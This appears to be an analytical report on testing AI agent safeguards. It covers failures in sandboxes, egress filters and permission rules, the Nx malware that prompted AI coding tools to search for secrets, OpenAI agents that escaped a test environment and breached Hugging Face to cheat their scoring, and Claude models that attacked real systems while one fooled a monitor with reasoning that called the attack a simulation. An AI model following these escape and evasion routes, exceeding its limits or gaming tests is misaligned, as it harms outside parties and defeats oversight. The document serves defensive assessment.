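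The results depend heavily on what counts as harm. A run is harmful if the agent uses a command or tool that the researchers listed as unsafe for that task, or changes the workspace in a way that breaks a general safety rule, for example by destroying files or leaking sensitive data. An LLM judge can add other harms, including dangerous advice to the user, but it can't clear a run that the rules have flagged. The rules alone caught 69.8% of the harmful runs.

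The researchers credited a refusal only if the agent had done no harm beforehand and had no clear safe way to carry out the task. If the agent refused when a safe way existed, they labelled the run "incapable", along with runs in which the agent failed, and left it out of the main harm rate. This stops a model from scoring well by refusing everything.

| Outcome | Share of all 9,308 runs |
|---|---|
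| Harm | 64.6% |
| Task completed safely | 20.7% |
| Incapable, including needless refusals | 12.5% |
| Justified refusal | 2.2% |

With the incapable runs left out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest harm rate, at 54.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 84.7%. GPT-5.4's rate was 63.9%.

The strict definition of a valid refusal accounts for little of the measured harm rate. When Hu and colleagues counted all 233 needless refusals as safe, the overall rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8% and the ranking of the models barely changed. Human reviewers checked 360 labels from runs that had relied on the LLM judge and agreed with 350. Three people who labelled 100 runs independently agreed less often, but they differed mostly over the type of harm or safe outcome, and less over whether harm had occurred.

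Changing the harness affected some models much more than the average. On a sample of 100 tasks, the mean harm rate across models was 70.5% with the researchers' own harness and about 68% with two others. But GPT-5.4's rate fell from 60.7% with the researchers' harness to 39.2% with one called Pi, and Opus 4.6's fell from 51.1% to 39.0%. Both models also failed or refused needlessly more often under Pi, and those runs don't count towards the harm rate. It would be overconfident to treat the published 54.7% for Opus 4.6 as a fixed property of the model.

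The researchers built a hazard into every task, and the agents had no classifier or approval prompt to stop them, so 54.7% is not the rate at which the model does damage in everyday work. The figures do show that a good record on older tests is a poor predictor of behaviour in a full workspace. Opus 4.6 complied with none of the harmful requests in AgentHarm, an established benchmark for agents, and fell for none of the attacks in two injection benchmarks. It still caused harm in 43.7% of the SABER tasks with planted instructions, excluding the incapable runs. Part of the reason is that SABER counts any harm in those workspaces, not just harm from obeying the planted instruction. Across all the models, 58.6% of the harmful runs in that group came from obeying the instruction, and most of the rest came from misunderstanding the task.

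The 2.2% isn't a success rate for refusals, because in many of the tasks the right response was to do the work by a safer method. For example, refusing would have been a mistake if an agent could free up disk space by moving one project's files instead of deleting everyone's. Justified refusals accounted for 206 of the 2,131 runs that ended safely, or just under 10%.

In another 103 runs, the agent stopped because of a risk only after causing harm. In one, GPT-5.4 ran a database script that deleted two tables, then inspected the script, identified the data loss and stopped. Anyone counting refusals from the agent's final message would record this run as a success.

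## Checking how sandboxes, egress filters and permissions fail

An agent that deletes two database tables before it detects the danger needs limits that don't depend on its judgement. Sandboxes, egress filters and permission rules provide such limits, but they also fail, and a model's refusal matters most when they do. An assessor therefore has to find out how these controls fail and how long they stay broken.

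### How each control enforces its limit

Claude Code runs sandboxed commands under restrictions set by an operating-system tool, Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. If a command tries to write a file outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks it. Anthropic also blocks changes to Claude Code's settings files inside those folders, because a command that could edit them could give itself more access.

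Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, and so do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. Sandboxed programs also share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel flaw could let one escape. Unless an administrator has turned reruns off, Claude can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. In auto mode, the classifier that approves or denies this request is itself a trained model.

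A virtual machine has its own kernel and file system, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host computer. Claude Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside one. The agent could reach only the user's chosen folder and a settings folder, and no component could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside it. When Cowork runs on a user's own computer, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the virtual machine now contains only shell commands and the code Claude writes. File access and web fetches run directly on the computer, under permission checks in the application. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, but an assessor now has to test those permission checks as well as the virtual machine. Neither design stops the agent from damaging files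 in the shared folder, and a flaw in the hypervisor could expose the host.

A default-deny egress proxy starts with an empty list of permitted destinations. The sandbox blocks a command's direct access to the network, so the command has to go through the proxy, which checks the requested host name against its lists. By default the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what a program sends, and Anthropic warns that a program may be able to disguise where the traffic is going. Even a default-deny proxy can let some unlisted hosts through. In Claude Code, an unlisted host usually leads to a request for approval, but in the mode that skips permission prompts, the proxy allows unlisted hosts unless someone has locked the list.

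Before running a chain of commands, Claude Code checks each part against the permission rules. It blocks the whole chain if any part matches a deny rule, but an allow rule approves only the parts it matches. A rule that denies access to a file covers the built-in file tools and common commands, but Anthropic's *Configure permissions* warns that it doesn't cover a script that opens the file itself. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the rule to the sandbox's restrictions, so the operating system enforces it on the script too.

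### Four kinds of failure

The script that opens a forbidden file is an example of a coverage gap, in which the control works but doesn't govern the path the action takes. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code can reach a user's files through its built-in tools or through the shell, and a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. The network has a similar gap, because the web-fetching tool doesn't follow the sandbox's list of permitted sites. An administrator who sets that list may wrongly think it confines the whole agent.

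A misconfiguration is a suitable control that someone has left off or set wrongly. For example, if a component that the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, even when a user has turned it on. Engineers call this failing open. A control that fails closed blocks everything when something goes wrong, and people soon notice because their work stops. Anthropic also offers a separate program that sandboxes the whole agent, and it fails closed when its settings file is missing. It still starts, but it blocks all network access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns users not to take a clean start as proof that their settings loaded. Users can also create misconfigurations gradually, by loosening permissions that get in their way.

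Sometimes a control is on and correctly set, but harm occurs through a route it permits. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* describes researchers who got credentials out of an NVIDIA agent sandbox through approved services such as GitHub, without exploiting a conventional software flaw. The OpenAI agents similarly reached the internet through a package service.

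The fourth kind is a flaw in the enforcing software that keeps the control from working as configured. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two such flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox, both present from its general release on October 20, 2025. The first caused a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic to allow all of it, until a fix on November 26. The second let specially written host names past the filter. Anthropic says it fixed the second flaw on March 31, 2026, but Aonan Guan, a researcher who reported it, dates the fix to a slightly later version.

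GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws, gives the first flaw a severity score of only 2.3 out of 10. That score understates the harm to a team that had blocked all traffic because it didn't trust the agent, since that team lost its whole egress filter. The entry names a software library that Claude Code uses, and Guan complained that most Claude Code users wouldn't know the library existed.

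### Project settings that ran before the trust prompt

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder, and nothing in the project is supposed to run until the developer answers. But between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code before then.

In the simplest case, a settings file in the project defined a hook. Claude Code read project settings at startup, before it displayed the question, so the hook ran automatically. A developer who had downloaded the project only to review someone's changes could have run an attacker's code without approving anything. The attack never reached the model, so no refusal could have stopped it.

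Anthropic fixed this by waiting until the user accepts the prompt before reading or running a project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet. The advice is sensible because the same mistake can recur wherever a program reads a project file too early. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records a case involving plugins for Yarn, a tool that installs software packages. Anthropic fixed that case in version 1.0.39 of Claude Code, but this evidently didn't fix the others, since NIST's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* describes another way for project code to run before the prompt, which remained until version 1.0.111.

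This was a software flaw, although it resembles a coverage gap because the trust prompt controlled what happened after the user answered it, and the damage came earlier. An assessor who tested only what happens when a user declines to trust a folder could have missed the flaw.

### Files that left through an approved address

In the Cowork case, a malicious file got Claude to upload a user's documents through Anthropic's own address, which the egress filter allowed. The file supplied a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude used it for the upload.

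Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a set of places Claude could safely contact. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a destination permits everything a program can do there. For example, the address Cowork used to reach the model also accepted file uploads to any customer's account.

The fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that forwards a request to Anthropic only if it carries the session token issued to that machine. The proxy rejects an upload that uses the attacker's key, even though it goes to the same address as legitimate requests. Anthropic put this check inside the machine because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. The fix covers only requests to Anthropic, so an administrator who allows other destinations has to check whether an attacker could receive data at each one. For example, allowing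 all of GitHub lets an agent reach a site where strangers also have accounts, and Anthropic's sandbox guide warns that broad entries like this can create ways to leak data.

Anthropic also concludes that custom components are usually the weak point. The hypervisors and other widely used isolation tools it used held up, while its own proxy failed. The network flaws in Claude Code fit this pattern, since they were also in Anthropic's code. In the Cowork case, though, a better-tested proxy with the same list would also have let the files out.

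Anthropic's view that the model layer couldn't have helped is less convincing here than in the phishing exercise, where the user had supplied the instruction. These instructions came from a file, and the user hadn't asked for an upload, so a refusal had some chance of stopping the upload. The token check is still the better remedy because it rejects the attacker's key on every attempt.

The flaw also remained after people knew about it, so the time a control is broken includes the time to repair it as well as the time to notice. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the flaw came to light in Claude Code in October 2025. The security firm PromptArmor found it in Cowork in January 2026 and said that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it.

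### What NVIDIA's testers kept finding

Both Claude cases involved controls that someone had built. Many agents lack the controls altogether, according to NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which describes six months of attacks by the company's red team, a group that tests systems by attacking them. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that ran all the time, and most were connected to a chat service. When the team could exploit one, it usually found the same faults:

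- Anyone on the internal network could use the agent, including its access to other people's accounts.
- The agent's tools let it run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted outgoing network traffic.
- The agent could read passwords and keys in plain text.

NVIDIA gives no counts, so we can't tell what share of agents had each fault, but it does describe what happened when a control was present. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. When there was a strict egress filter, the team had to work through the agent itself, which made its attacks slower and less reliable, partly because agents began refusing and the testers had to restart or manipulate the sessions.

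Refusals can add more security in a well-contained system, at least against an attacker who needs many steps. Without an egress filter, an attacker who gets one piece of code to run may be able to open a direct connection and no longer need the model. If a filter blocks that connection, the attacker has to keep sending requests through the model, which may refuse any of them.

When the filter blocked direct theft over the network, the testers could often still get the agent to reveal credentials in the chat, which was a permitted route. NVIDIA's remedy is to keep lasting credentials out of the agent's reach and issue short-lived ones with narrow permissions when a task needs them.

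NVIDIA's list of recommended measures starts with access control, followed by sandboxing, egress limits and credential protection, and ends with using a recent model. NVIDIA has a commercial interest, since its own sandbox is among those it recommends, but the testers' experience supports putting the coded controls first. They found that system prompts and LLM judges often failed against a plausible story or gradual pressure.

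### Failing per request and failing per deployment

Suppose a model fails to refuse 1% of harmful requests and receives 1,000 of them over a year. About 10 succeed, scattered through the year. Now suppose an egress filter lets everything through for 1% of the year, just under four days, and blocks everything the rest of the time. If 1,000 attempts to send data out are spread evenly over the year, about 10 succeed, but all of them fall within the time the filter is open.

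The risks differ even though the averages are the same. An attacker who tries the filter once a day will eventually find it open and can then send everything at once, because every transfer succeeds until someone closes the filter.

Repeating a test also reveals less about a filter than about a model. The 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test set an upper limit on a model's miss rate, even after allowing for repeated scenarios. If an egress filter blocks 720 connections in one afternoon, the assessor learns only that it blocked that kind of connection that afternoon. Checks on different days and different installations would provide better evidence. Misconfigurations vary between installations, while a software flaw can affect every installation of the same version at once.

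Refusals can prevent most data thefts while a filter is failing to block traffic. Teams that had set Claude Code to block all traffic could have been exposed for 37 days. Suppose one of them faced 20 attempted thefts a day, or 740 in total, and only the model's refusals could stop them. Without refusals, all 740 would have succeeded. If the model missed 0.1% of attempts and each was independent, refusals would have prevented nearly all the thefts, but the chance of at least one would still have been 1 − 0.999⁷⁴⁰, or about 52%.

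Regular testing shortens this exposure. If a fault appears at a random time and a test every T days would reveal it, the fault stays hidden for T/2 days on average. With one fault a year and immediate repair, the filter would be open for these shares of the year:

| Test interval | Average time hidden | Share of the year open |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Half a day | 0.14% |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 1% |
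| Every 91 days | 45.5 days | 12.5% |

The calculation works only for faults that the test can reveal. An attempt to reach any unlisted site would have exposed Claude Code's first network flaw on the day of release. The same test would have passed throughout the five months of the second flaw, because the filter still blocked ordinary host names that weren't on the list. An attacker who knew how to write the host name could have got past the filter every time, and measuring the share of ordinary test traffic it blocked would not have revealed this.

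### What to check and how often

The most worrying failures leave almost no sign. Anthropic notes that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out by a permitted route, the log records only a successful, authorised request. An assessor therefore has to find that route before an attacker does, by reading the list of permitted destinations and working out what each one allows. The schedule below is based on how each fault arises.

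| Failure | How it shows itself | What to check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | A forbidden action succeeds through another tool | Try the same harmless test action through every tool and connector | When anyone adds a tool, and after updates |
| Misconfiguration | Often no error; a test that should fail succeeds | Try to write outside the permitted folders and connect to an unlisted site | Daily by script, and after any settings change |
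| Permitted route | A normal, authorised request in the log | For each destination, list what it accepts and whose accounts can receive data | Before adding a destination, then every few months |
| Flaw in the enforcing software | A security advisory, or nothing | Compare installed versions, including libraries, with published flaws | Daily by script |

The test has to run where the agent's commands run. In Claude Code, commands that a user types directly usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to run the test commands. If Claude offers to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox, the tester should decline, because the rerun wouldn't test the sandbox. Administrators can remove two sources of misconfiguration by setting Claude Code to exit when the sandbox can't start and to forbid reruns outside it.

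After an agent has run unattended, someone should also review the folders it could write to. Anthropic warns that a session that can change certain configuration files could leave a hook or permission rule that takes effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. Testing the sandbox during the first session wouldn't reveal this.

Automatic updates help with the software flaws. According to NIST's record, users on Claude Code's standard update channel received the trust-prompt fix automatically, while others had to install it by hand.

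### What isolation hides from security teams

Many companies rely on endpoint detection and response (EDR) software to monitor each computer for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contains Claude also keeps EDR out, so EDR on the host can detect that a virtual machine is running but can't inspect the programs in it.

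Anthropic still tells administrators that EDR can't inspect the virtual machine. Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, where a company's EDR can't observe them either. Anthropic once told customers that Cowork activity didn't appear in audit logs or in its Compliance API, a service for retrieving records of use, but the Compliance API now includes it. Companies on Team and Enterprise plans can also export events that cover prompts, tool use and errors.

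Anthropic acknowledges that retrieving event logs afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), suggests live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and a way to halt an agent. An upload can finish in seconds, so staff who read the log an hour later may discover a theft too late to stop it.

Companies that run agents on their own systems can regain some visibility by logging traffic at the egress proxy, as Anthropic recommends. But unless the proxy decrypts the traffic, the log will record where the traffic went but not what it contained. In the Cowork case, such a log would have recorded just another connection to Anthropic.

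## Comparing outcomes with and without refusals

A log records what an agent did, but to measure how much a safeguard adds, an assessor also needs to know what the agent would have done without it. The ideal experiment runs the same attacks with the safeguard on and off and measures the difference in harm. Trajectory Labs did this for the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex. Refusals are harder to test because they are trained into the model and can't be switched off. A developer would have to train a second version that refuses less and run the same attacks on both.

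Real incidents allow rougher comparisons. In one, malware gave similar tasks to many people's AI tools, and some refused. In others, developers reduced or switched off learned safeguards for testing and afterwards tried to work out what those safeguards would have prevented.

### The Nx attack

In August 2025, an attacker stole a credential for publishing Nx, a set of software-development packages, and released versions that contained malware. The malware collected each victim's access tokens for GitHub and for npm, the registry that distributes the packages, and published them in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for three AI command-line tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with approval prompts turned off and instructed it to search for files worth stealing.

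Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by a cloud security company, covers more than 1,000 of the victims and gives these figures for the AI part of the attack:

| What happened | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| The victim had at least one AI tool | About 50% | Victims |
| The model refused | Almost 25% | Interactions with Claude |
| Default workspace limits stopped the search | Almost 25% | Interactions with Gemini |
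| The AI tool succeeded in taking data | Under 25% | "Cases" |

Multiplying these shares is not a valid way to estimate the success rate, even though the result is close to the reported one. Half the victims had a tool, three quarters of the searches got past refusals and three quarters got past the workspace limits, which gives 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 28%. But the refusals in the table are Claude's and the workspace limits are Gemini's, so no search had to get past both. The groups of users also overlap, since about 15% of victims had two or more of the tools. Many searches failed for other reasons, such as an account without credit or a broken login, and many covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

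Wiz doesn't define a "case". It found that files had leaked in 250 cases, affecting 225 people. Those figures fit the last row if a case means any victim in the sample, with or without an AI tool. Under that definition, up to 45% of the victims who had a tool lost files through it, which is much worse than "under a quarter" suggests.

Refusals did not prevent the main theft, which ordinary code carried out. More than 1,700 users had secrets published, and each lost at least a GitHub token, because the malware needed the token to create the repository. All of these users would still have had secrets published if the model had refused every search. The attacker later used stolen tokens to expose more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts.

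The AI tools took about 20,000 files, in which Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000. If we assume that Claude ran all the searches and refused a quarter of them, and that the refused searches would have been as productive as the rest, the AI tools would have found at most 133 secrets without refusals (100 ÷ 0.75). The refusals kept at most about 33 secrets from leaking, which is less than 2% of the total. This rough estimate leaves out the value of files that contained no passwords or keys, and the two totals may not come from the same set of victims, but no reasonable correction would make refusals a major defence against this malware.

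The refusal rate might not hold in another attack either. The attacker used three versions of the prompt, and Wiz found that changing the wording affected whether models refused. Gemini's workspace limits didn't depend on wording, but like the refusals, they restricted only the model's own actions, so neither could stop the main theft. To prevent it, a developer would have needed to install the package somewhere without access to the tokens.

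### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The malware in the Nx attack barely needed the models. In July 2026, by contrast, agents running on OpenAI's own models did the hacking themselves, breaking out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's production servers. At the time, OpenAI was measuring the models' skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software.

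In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" and ran without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. OpenAI's August technical report adds that they lacked the production system prompts and automatic reviewer. The company left out these safeguards to measure the most the models could do, since a refusal shows little about whether a model could have completed the task.

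The models probably retained some trained restraint. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation group METR and a Redwood Research researcher, attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as METR could tell, neither was a "helpful-only" model, trained to comply with any request. OpenAI hasn't published how far it reduced the refusals, so the incident isn't a clean test of a model without them.

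The agents got out through Artifactory, the package service that OpenAI ran on its internal network. By late May, they had found a flaw that let them use it to reach outside sites, and they also used it to leave one another messages. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop.

Artifactory crashed under the agents' activity on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents got out again through a different flaw. They broke into Hugging Face's production servers between July 11 and 13, using login credentials that people had left exposed online and further flaws in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

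The tasks gave agents a reason to try to get out of the sandbox. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

METR's account also gives some idea of what the remaining restraint achieved. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account. METR found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did. Some of its searches for such concerns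 covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, and it relied heavily on AI agents to read them, so we can't estimate a refusal rate from these examples. Even a fairly high rate might not have helped much, because if one agent in ten had refused, the other nine could have carried out the same steps and posted the results for everyone.

### What OpenAI tested afterwards

OpenAI then built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. It found that the rate can be more than 100 times lower with the production harness and system prompt than with the simple prompts it uses to test research models.

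OpenAI calls the experiments behind this number preliminary. It writes that the rate "can" drop this far, which may describe the best result rather than the typical one. It doesn't give the starting rate or the number of runs, and it credits the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another.

The result is also more about instructions than refusal training. OpenAI's production prompt for Codex encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. If adding this prompt changes behaviour a hundredfold, much of the restraint that customers observe may depend on it, and a company that uses its own prompt instead could lose some of that restraint. The harness changed at the same time, so the test can't separate its effect from the prompt's.

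A hundredfold drop could still leave many harmful runs. If half of all agents would otherwise attack outside systems, 0.5% still would after the drop. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and 0.5% of 20,000 agents is 100, any of which could share what it finds. But METR found that agents joined partly because others already had. With so few willing to start, the message board might never have grown, and the breach might have become much more than 100 times less likely. Because the agents influenced one another, the rate per agent isn't enough to show how much less likely the breach would have been.

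OpenAI also ran Codex's automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging, but the records can't show what the agents would have tried next if they had been blocked, and these agents were unusually persistent. Trajectory Labs' live test of the reviewer doesn't answer this question either, because it involved planted instructions and less determined misbehaviour.

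The finding about classifiers is easier to believe but less informative. OpenAI reports that its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe, which was almost inevitable because the exercise consists of writing attacks. METR didn't assess the classifiers but thinks it likely that they would have blocked many of the agents' actions. So an ordinary customer probably couldn't have repeated the incident by giving the public product the same tasks. But the test doesn't show whether a classifier can distinguish hacking that OpenAI had requested from hacking that it hadn't.

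OpenAI also reports that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and staff had let the test continue after the alert in June.

OpenAI calls for several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation, and says that no single control "should ever be assumed to be fully robust". The July failure illustrates why independence matters. OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped one agent from reaching the internet directly, but the agent then went through Artifactory. The other network rules, however strict, couldn't help while agents could get around them through a shared service. OpenAI is now adding a second layer of network isolation outside the sandbox. It also plans to have its own AI agents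 attack these defences regularly, because ordinary system changes can open new gaps.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic reported three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four, Claude was taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

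- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four separate runs, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, then broke into the systems of unrelated companies. It stopped after recognising that one of them was real.
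- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to abandon the task and later broke into an outsider's machine.

These incidents are better evidence about refusals than OpenAI's because, according to Anthropic, the models kept their safety training. They ran without Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring, so that training was almost the only safeguard left once the network was open.

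The six runs that Anthropic found in July are about 0.004% of the 141,006 it searched, but this percentage is not a miss rate. Anthropic searched runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in most of them Claude may never have found the connection or had any reason to use it. The search also missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

A refusal at the start would have been wrong, because the exercise was legitimate. Claude needed to stop partway, when the evidence showed that it had left the exercise. Stopping partway is harder than declining an openly harmful request, and refusal rates in standard tests don't measure it.

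### Which safeguards would have stopped Claude

Anthropic tested several safeguards on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The offline monitor in the table is an AI system that reviews transcripts after a run, so it can report harm but not block it.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
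| Auto mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model described the harm |

The instructions triggered the cyber classifiers that come with released models such as Claude Fable 5 within the first 7,000 tokens. Those instructions described a hacking exercise, so the early flags show little about Claude's later behaviour. Anthropic therefore also scored the actions without the instructions. Each of the three classifiers it tried flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

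This is the strongest result of the three, but the classifiers flagged many turns before Claude had reached the internet, when it was still doing what Anthropic wanted, so they would have prevented the incidents by stopping the exercise itself. A company that uses Claude for authorised security testing may need to run it without the classifiers, and so lose this protection. Anthropic already gives some partners access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

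Auto mode is meant for this finer judgement, because it compares each action with what the user wants. Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. The table's percentages are shares of actions, so they don't give the chance of stopping an attack, which depends on what the agent does after a denial. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after auto mode blocked it. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was blocked again.

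Auto mode asks a person after three denials in a row. If denials were independent, any three consecutive actions would all be denied 29% of the time at Mythos 5's denial rate and 17% at Opus 4.7's. At the internal model's rate, the chance would be about 1 in 3,000. Real denials probably cluster around the most dangerous steps, which would bring a person in sooner.

Even the internal model might have triggered a request for approval, because auto mode also asks for one after 20 blocks in a session. The transcript contains more than 1,300 actions, so a 7% block rate would mean over 90 blocks. Anthropic doesn't discuss this limit in its assessment and considers the low rate too weak to have reliably prevented harm. It suggests that the attack looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode's instructions tell the classifier not to block. A request for approval is also useful only if someone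 is there to answer it, and these runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

### A monitor that believed the model

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because its input included the model's reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The monitor relied on this claim and classified the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

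Mythos 5's reasoning during the incident did not reliably reflect the evidence. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had not taken part in the incident, and these copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted the results that way in only 1% of its actions.

Removing the reasoning isn't a complete solution, because the monitor would then have missed the incident with the internal research model. The monitor couldn't detect any harm from that model's actions alone, and flagged the incident only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises a flag, though this would produce more false alarms.

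Auto mode's classifier did far better than the monitor on Mythos 5, which supports Anthropic's decision not to show the classifier the agent's prose. But the two systems also have different instructions and purposes, so access to the prose may not explain the whole difference.

### How often the models stopped by themselves

In July, Anthropic took some comfort that its newest model at the time, an internal research model, had recognised a real company and stopped without being told to. Later replays suggested that this was luck. Anthropic restarted the model many times from the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions each time. It stopped again in only 5.5% of the replays. From the same point, Claude Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14% of the time and Opus 5 never did.

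How bad a 5.5% stopping rate is depends on whether the model keeps reconsidering. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If it instead tends to stick with its first decision, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Even if the chances are independent, the model could do a lot of damage in 500 actions.

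Small changes to the instructions had much larger effects. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 near its harmful actions with a reminder of which systems were part of the exercise. When the reminder came immediately before the next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. With three of its own turns in between, it stopped 40% of the time, and without a reminder it never stopped. A boundary stated only at the start of a ten-hour run may therefore have much less effect on the model's actions later in the run.

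Opus 4.7 held back more often when it saw signs that it lacked permission. In replays of the moment when it found the real company, it interacted with the company's systems about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and a direct prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 already believed that and had assumed the company was part of the exercise.

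A model also needs a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task with the command provided for that, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into someone else's system. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working exit and promised no penalty for using it, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A refusal rate measured in one harness may therefore depend as much on the exits in that harness as on the model.

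Anthropic also recreated the incidents in simulation, using another AI system to simulate the model's environment and tempt it to misbehave. In the capture-the-flag scenario, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The remaining runs weren't all refusals, since a model can also fail or run out of time before causing severe harm.

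Those rates may be too high. Every model that caused severe harm had concluded, correctly, that at least part of its simulated surroundings was fake. The rates also come from a test designed to provoke harm, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. The improvement from Mythos 5 to its successors is more convincing than the exact figures, because it also appeared when Anthropic gave models coding tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing the sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of those runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

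The simulation closest to a controlled comparison was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had also trained on tasks that rewarded cheating attacked in 38% of runs, while ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. Both had the same sandbox and available flaws, so the difference came from the training. This shows that a model's training can matter a great deal when containment is weak, but it doesn't measure how much refusal training adds, because Anthropic trained the variant to cheat and didn't remove its refusals.

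### How far to trust tests made after the event

OpenAI and Anthropic ran nearly all these tests themselves, after learning what had happened, and both sell the safeguards they tested. They also chose the safeguards and transcripts. Because the transcripts all contained serious misbehaviour, the results can't show how often the same safeguards would interrupt legitimate work. A monitor that Anthropic built after the incidents reliably catches this behaviour, but that is weak evidence that it would catch the next incident, which may look different.

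Anthropic revised its conclusions after looking more closely. In July, it wrote that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. By September, it still found this true of the cyber classifiers, but auto mode had mostly failed on one incident. Anthropic also withdrew its claim that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and now describes the models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless. These revisions are a reason to treat OpenAI's preliminary experiments with caution, since OpenAI hasn't yet published a similar follow-up.

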